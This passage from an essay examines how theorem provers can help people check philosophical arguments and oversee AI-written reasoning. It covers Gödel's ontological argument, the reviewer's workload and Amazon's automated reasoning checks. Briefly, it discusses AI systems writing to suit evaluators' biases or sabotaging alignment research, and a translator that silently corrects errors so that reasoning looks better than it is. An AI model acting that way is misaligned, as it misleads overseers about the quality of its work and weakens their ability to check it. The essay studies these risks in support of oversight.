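Another approach is to train a model to write arguments in a form that makes their assumptions easier to see. *Pramana* (Sathish, 2026) uses a scheme based on Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic that Gaṅgeśa systematized in the fourteenth century. The model first states what is in doubt and the source of its evidence, such as observation, inference or testimony. It then writes a five-part argument, tests the opposite conclusion, checks for fallacies, and states whether it has reached knowledge or only a hypothesis.

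The five parts are a thesis, a reason, a general rule with an example, an application of the rule to the case, and the conclusion. For the argument about blame, the general rule might be "Wherever someone deserves blame for an act, that person is responsible for it", and the example might be someone who broke a promise. A model that followed the scheme would have to state the bridging premise. It would also have to give the source of that premise, which a prover does not require.

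Sathish trained a small open model with 8 billion parameters on 55 worked examples. The examples were all logic puzzles, such as deducing who owns which pet, so the study contains no philosophical arguments. The trained model answered all 10 test questions correctly, but only 4 of its answers followed the required format.

Other figures in the same paper conflict with that result. A breakdown by type of problem adds up to 4 correct answers out of 10. In a comparison that cut answers off after 256 tokens, the model scored 40% both before and after training. Even without these conflicts, 10 out of 10 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 70%. Sathish built a connection to Z3 but did not use it in the evaluation, so no solver checked the reasoning. *Pramana* offers a format worth testing, but little evidence that it improves reasoning.

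### Gödel's argument for God

Researchers have used provers on Kurt Gödel's ontological argument for more than a decade. The argument begins with axioms about "positive" properties and concludes that a God-like being, one with every positive property, necessarily exists. It uses a modal logic that also allows quantification over properties. Isabelle can handle this logic by treating each proposition as a property of possible worlds. A proposition is then necessary in a world if it is true in every world that counts as possible from there.

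The prover found a serious mistake. A study presented in 2016 showed that the axioms in Gödel's 1970 manuscript are inconsistent, as Benzmüller (2026) recounts in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*. Roughly, the problem is this:

1. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily brings all the thing's properties with it. He did not require the thing to have that property.
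2. A property that nothing can have, such as being both round and square, brings every property with it, because there can be no exceptions. So it is an essence of everything.
3. A thing has necessary existence only if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Nothing can have the property in step 2, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. But the axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and they also imply that a positive property must be possible.

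The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument avoids this by requiring that a thing have its own essence. Benzmüller writes in *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) that Gödel had included the same condition in an earlier version.

Researchers have also used provers to clarify what supporters of the repaired argument must accept. The axioms of Scott's version entail modal collapse, which means that everything true is necessarily true. The proof doesn't settle whether this is a fault. Critics treat it as a reason to reject the argument, but at least one scholar has argued that Gödel intended it.

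In recent work, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped Benzmüller translate 30 Isabelle files into Lean and wrote Lean proofs for their theorems. A separate program compared 548 pairs of statements and found no differences, so readers don't have to trust Claude's translation. This check was possible because both versions were formal. A program can't compare an English essay with formulas in this way because the essay lacks that formal structure.

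Listing the axioms behind each Lean proof also showed that, in one version of the argument, the Isabelle proof that a God-like being is possible had cited an axiom it did not need. Automatic provers could often prove the steps. Six provers together proved 232 of 294 theorems from the collection within a minute each.

Benzmüller then used Claude to help answer three questions that he and Scott had left open. The answers depend on a footnote to one of Gödel's axioms. Under that axiom, if two properties are positive, having both is positive too, and the footnote extends this to "any number of summands". Taken literally, "any number" includes zero, and this reading gives quick proofs for all three questions. But the proofs depend on the zero case, and Benzmüller considers them too easy to be convincing.

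He therefore recommends reading the footnote as "at least two different properties". The questions still have positive answers, but in one version of the argument it no longer follows that a God-like being is possible unless another definition also changes. The result depends on how the footnote is read, just as the argument about blame depends on the sense of "could avoid". Isabelle and Lean can establish what follows from each reading, but not which one Gödel meant.

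The first proofs also seemed to use terms that refer to a particular possible world. Isabelle's encoding allows such terms, but the modal language of Gödel's argument has none, so Isabelle can accept a proof that falls outside the argument's own logic. Benzmüller wrote a program to detect these terms and found replacement proofs without them. In an earlier version of his article, he conjectured that one kind of hidden term could never make a difference. Björn Lindheim, working with a group of Claude agents, refuted the conjecture with a machine-checked proof and settled several of the article's other open points within days.

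This is good evidence that AI systems can help with formal metaphysics once the formulas exist, but much weaker evidence that they can turn philosophical prose into formulas. Gödel wrote his argument largely in symbols, and logicians had spent years formalizing it before Claude was involved.

It is hard to find a published trial that has a model formalize ordinary philosophical prose in Isabelle or Lean and then measures whether the formulas are faithful to it, and there may be none. Even research on translating English into first-order logic lacks a unified definition of its task, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). So nobody can give a reliable error rate for AI formalizations of philosophical essays.

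### Why mathematics is different

Mathematics has moved much faster. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

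A prover is especially useful in mathematics, where proofs are often long and premises are seldom disputed. A reader who trusts Lean can check the theorem's statement and definitions and skip the proof, which may take thousands of lines. The proof about blame takes only seven lines, and a patient reader can check it without a computer. Readers disagree about its premises and predicates, which Lean would take as given.

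Even in mathematics, someone has to check the formal statement, because a green checkmark "can still certify the wrong theorem", as Naskręcki (2026) warns in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The philosophers Tanswell and Berg (2025) go further in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, arguing that proofs generated by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, even if a computer verifies them or a person checks them.

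Their objection would apply even if every formula faithfully translated the argument. For someone checking an essay about blame, the objection matters less than the risk of a bad translation, because the proof is short enough to understand directly.

### Is it worth formalizing an argument that a prover can't settle?

One reason to formalize an argument is that the translator must settle questions that prose can leave open. In the argument about blame, these include whether failures to act count as things people do, whether blame requires responsibility, and what "could avoid" means. A careful reader might notice all three without a prover, but careful reading is not always enough. The inconsistency in Gödel's axioms became known only 46 years after he wrote the manuscript.

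Countermodels are also useful to readers who never look at a formula. The countermodel with two senses of "could avoid" describes a position that someone might hold, and a defender of the argument has to explain what is wrong with it. Benzmüller describes the method used on Gödel's argument as exploration, in which researchers run a conjecture through provers and a model finder and use each result to choose what to test next. A proof or countermodel used this way can be valuable even if it doesn't decide whether the original argument is good.

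Logical notation can make an argument look more exact than it is. The formulas treat Blame as a precise predicate even if the writer has only a vague idea of blame. Readers may also give the prover's result too much authority. *Thinking Machines* (2025) objects to calling the proofs in mathematics textbooks "informal proofs", because the term may suggest that only formal proofs are fully legitimate. A philosophical argument could likewise seem less legitimate if a system reported that it "failed verification" when the argument had only left out an obvious premise.

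Errors can also be harder to notice in formulas than in English. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that models can write plausible formal statements whose mistakes take experts time to find. Someone who can't read logic may have to trust the translation, which leaves them worse off than they were with the original essay.

How much this matters depends on what the system reports. For the argument about blame, a bare verdict of "valid" is correct for one translation but hides the shift in meaning. A reader can see what to dispute if the system also lists the bridging premise, describes the countermodel and explains that the proof needs "could avoid" to have the same sense throughout. But the system can report the shift only if a person or model has first tried using two predicates, because the prover does not suggest that itself.

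## How much human judgement does oversight of this kind still need?

An AI system can write philosophical arguments faster than anyone can read them closely, so its overseers need a way to judge the arguments without redoing all the thinking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which is about research on making AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks evaluation could be an obstacle even if the systems are not trying to sabotage the research. For example, a system might write whatever suits its evaluators' biases.

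Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In physics or biology, experiments expose many mistakes, and people can check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and thinking about the distant future, people can mostly only think and argue. The difference lies in the available checks and not in how deep the ideas are. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. (A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual progress too.)

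In conceptual research, a theorem prover can formally check only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. We still have to judge the premises by thinking about them, for example when an argument depends on whether people can be responsible for what they could not avoid.

Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, but he considers even their disagreement about quality a reason for pessimism. He mainly hopes that AI systems can do a great deal of experimental alignment research, which is easier to evaluate, and use it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. For now, people judge conceptual work by reading it, as experts will in a contest with $11,000 in prizes, announced in *AI philosophy competition*. In *Automated alignment is harder than you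 think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks. Automated research would then contain errors that nobody notices, and a safety assessment based on it could be persuasive and disastrously wrong.

### The reviewer's workload

A reviewer who leaves the inference to a prover still has to approve:

- each premise
- the meaning of each predicate and name
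- each formula, including the conclusion's
- every premise that the system added during repair, along with its formula

Suppose an argument has 20 premises and a repair loop has added five more. The number of predicates and names is harder to guess. The argument about blame had five predicates and names for four formulas, while FOLIO's story about the school club had 20 for six sentences. At those rates, 21 formulas would have between 26 and 70. The estimate below assumes 40, and its minutes are also assumptions.

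| Decision | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this premise acceptable? | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| Does this formula match its sentence? | 26 | 2 | 52 |
| What does this predicate or name mean? | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The total is 91 decisions, which take about three and a half hours. A reviewer who got 98% of the decisions right would still make about two mistakes.

A careful reader would have to think about the premises anyway. The formulas and predicates take another 92 minutes, but the reviewer then doesn't have to check the inference by hand. The extra time is worthwhile for a long or intricate proof, but not for the seven-line proof about blame. If an AI system wrote 100 such arguments a day, one person could approve about two of them.

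Running the prover before the review can save some work. If the proof uses only 12 of the 20 original premises, the conclusion follows from those 12 and the added premises, so the reviewer can ignore the other eight. If the number of predicates falls in proportion, the review takes about two hours and 25 minutes. But if the prover finds no proof, the reviewer still has to check all the formulas, because the fault could be in any of them.

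### Letting a model choose what to review

Another way to save time is to have a model pick out the formulas most likely to be wrong. Brunello and colleagues tried this on two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS. They first corrected the datasets' formulas by hand, which gave them an answer key for checking the model's picks.

In one design, a model receives a sentence, the original formula and the meanings of the predicates. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "?" if the sentence is ambiguous or the model is unsure. If it answers "no" or "?", it also writes a replacement formula. The reviewer starts with any answers the program could not read, then takes the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items.

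In the other design, the model ignores the original formula, writes its own formula and then judges the one it wrote. The table shows the share of items that a person had to review before 90% of the formulas were right, when the model was Gemma 4 31B.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's own formulas, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma judges its own formulas and sets the order | 23% | 9% |
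| Gemma judges the original formulas and sets the order | Under 20% | About 5% |

Part of the reduction in work comes from Gemma's formulas rather than its choice of what to review. On MALLS, using its formulas cut the work from 76% to 29% even when the review order was random. Judging the original formulas probably worked best because a "yes" then meant that two different sources, the dataset's makers and Gemma, agreed. In the other design, Gemma judged its own formulas.

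A reviewer who stops at 90% accuracy leaves about 27 of the 275 FOLIO items wrong. Gemma passed some of these, which puts them at the end of the review queue. It passed about half of all the items, and more than 97% of those were right. That is a good rate for a dataset, but one wrong formula can make an argument fail. If a model passes ten formulas and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong.

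These results are also optimistic in other ways. The reviewer was a program that corrected every faulty formula it reached, whereas the two people who made the answer key sometimes disagreed at first. One FOLIO item can contain six sentences, so reviewing 20% of the items may take more than 20% of the work. The method also saved much less effort with the older model GPT-4o-mini, because the reviewer had to look at 40% to 50% of the FOLIO items. Brunello and colleagues recommend testing the method on a small sample before using it with a new model or dataset.

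### When the translator hides a mistake

*LeanSide* gives some evidence about how people review translations. In 23 sessions of up to two hours, university students wrote proofs in linear algebra and revised them using the system's feedback. None knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. Beside each step, the system showed its interpretation, translated back from Lean into English. A green mark meant that Lean had accepted the step, except on assumptions, which were always marked green.

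The system misrepresented about 3.5% of all steps but 19% of the incorrect ones, often by silently correcting the mistake. The 19% matters more because an overseer reads an argument mainly to find its incorrect steps.

A silent correction to an intermediate step can be harmless, because the conclusion does follow if the proof still goes from the right premises to the right conclusion. A correction does harm if it changes a premise or the conclusion. Any silent correction also does harm if the overseer uses the results to decide how far to trust the AI system, because the system's reasoning will look better than it is and the overseer may then check less of its work.

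The students noticed most of the misrepresented steps, agreeing with the experts on 83% of them. In 11 rounds of revision, a student found a mistake because the system had corrected it and the verified statement differed from what the student had written. But they missed three misrepresentations, usually because the system had proved the altered statement and marked the step green. All three led to unproductive revisions. Students tended to look first at the steps with error messages.

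An overseer would probably notice fewer misinterpretations than the students did. The students had written the proofs, so they knew what each step was supposed to mean, while an overseer has only the AI system's text. The researchers also asked the students after each round whether every interpretation matched what they had meant, and few people would check so thoroughly without being asked.

In *LeanSide*, students must click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for the system's reading of every step before they can submit a proof. Most students left this until the end, so an early misreading could cause confusing errors in later steps. The designers considered asking for confirmation before showing any verdict, but feared this would be tedious and slow.

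For an overseer, it may be worth waiting to show the prover's result, because it can't influence a reviewer who hasn't seen it yet. This conflicts a little with running the prover first, because a reviewer who receives only the formulas used in a proof already knows that the prover found one.

### Approving the rules in advance

The workload would fall a great deal if many arguments shared the same premises and predicates, since a person could approve them once. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product for business rules that works this way. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the steps:

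1. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's ticket policy. In an example from AWS, passengers who want to correct the spelling of a name must send an email within 24 hours of buying the ticket.
2. The system turns the document into formal rules and variables, with a report that links each one to the text it came from.
3. People review the rules, edit them and test them on sample questions.
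4. The customer saves a version that can no longer change.
5. When a chatbot answers a passenger's question, a language model translates the answer into the approved variables, and the system checks it against the rules.

One human review can cover thousands of answers. But the language model still has to translate every answer into logic, and the result "VALID" applies only to what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might return "VALID" if no variable records whether a note is fake.

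AWS claims in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that the checks reach "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and it repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). "Up to" makes this a best case, and accuracy at detecting correct responses doesn't measure how often wrong ones pass the checks. AWS also acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer defines the rules.

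People may not be good at approving formal rules, either. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a study of people who reviewed changes to access policies, the rules that determine who may use what in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a tool that described in plain language which requests a policy allows. The tool derives the description from the policy itself and rejects a simplified version that departs too far from it. A reviewer of philosophical premises might likewise do better with sample cases that a formula allows or rules out than with the formula alone.

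### Does philosophy allow fixed rules?

An airline has the authority to decide what its own ticket policy means, but nobody has that authority over a phrase like "could avoid" in an argument about blame. Even business policies contain rules that are hard to define in advance. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a system that translates policies into code and Lean, gives the example "respond as soon as possible". HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) acknowledges that the AWS method isn't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement.

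Philosophers also make progress by giving up rules that had seemed safe. Many once accepted that a justified true belief is knowledge, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a well-known case of the same kind, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time. A checker with the old definition among its fixed rules would correctly report that this judgement contradicts them, and the right response would be to change the definition.

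Approved premises can still be useful if readers treat them as one position among several. A reviewer could keep one set for compatibilists and another for their opponents, then check each new argument against both. A conclusion that follows from both sets doesn't depend on which side is right. If it follows from only one, the reviewer knows which side has reason to reject the argument. This would work best for topics where philosophers have already laid out the main positions. But in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, and for some of those there may be no approved premises.

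### "Verified" is not "true"

Checking an argument with a theorem prover mainly gives the reviewer less to judge. Suppose a proof uses 12 premises and the reviewer finds nine of them uncontroversial. The reviewer can spend their time on the other three, or send them to a specialist. Without the proof, the reviewer would also have to judge whether the conclusion followed from the 12 premises.

However, someone has to decide which premises are uncontroversial. An AI system could make a first selection, but it might leave out a premise that the reviewer would dispute, just as Gemma passed some faulty formulas. The reviewer should at least read all 12 premises.

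People may mistake "verified" for "true". In an example from Carlsmith, a detective believes Bob's detailed, consistent alibi partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a good story. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same story would be weaker evidence. Similarly, a valid argument from someone who has never used a prover is a sign of some care. But a repair loop can keep adding premises until the prover accepts the argument, so the validity of the result is weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

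A verified step can also be worthless. One student in the *LeanSide* study read the comments in the Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides of an equation were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. Another found that the prover had used the final conclusion to prove a step.

When the system reported that a whole proof was verified, the students who had doubts became more confident only as they checked that each interpretation matched what they had meant. An overseer with a hundred arguments to review has much less time for this checking.

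A more careful label would help, such as "The conclusion follows from these 12 premises as translated. A person has approved nine of them." Whether reviewers would pay attention to it needs testing. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments on purpose, finding people who can't spot the flaws, and testing whether they can with AI help. Researchers could run the same test with a prover's report, giving it to only some reviewers. Some of the arguments should be valid but have a false premise. If reviewers who see "verified" accept more of these than reviewers who see only the English, the "verified" label does harm. The *LeanSide* study provides no such comparison, because every student used the system.
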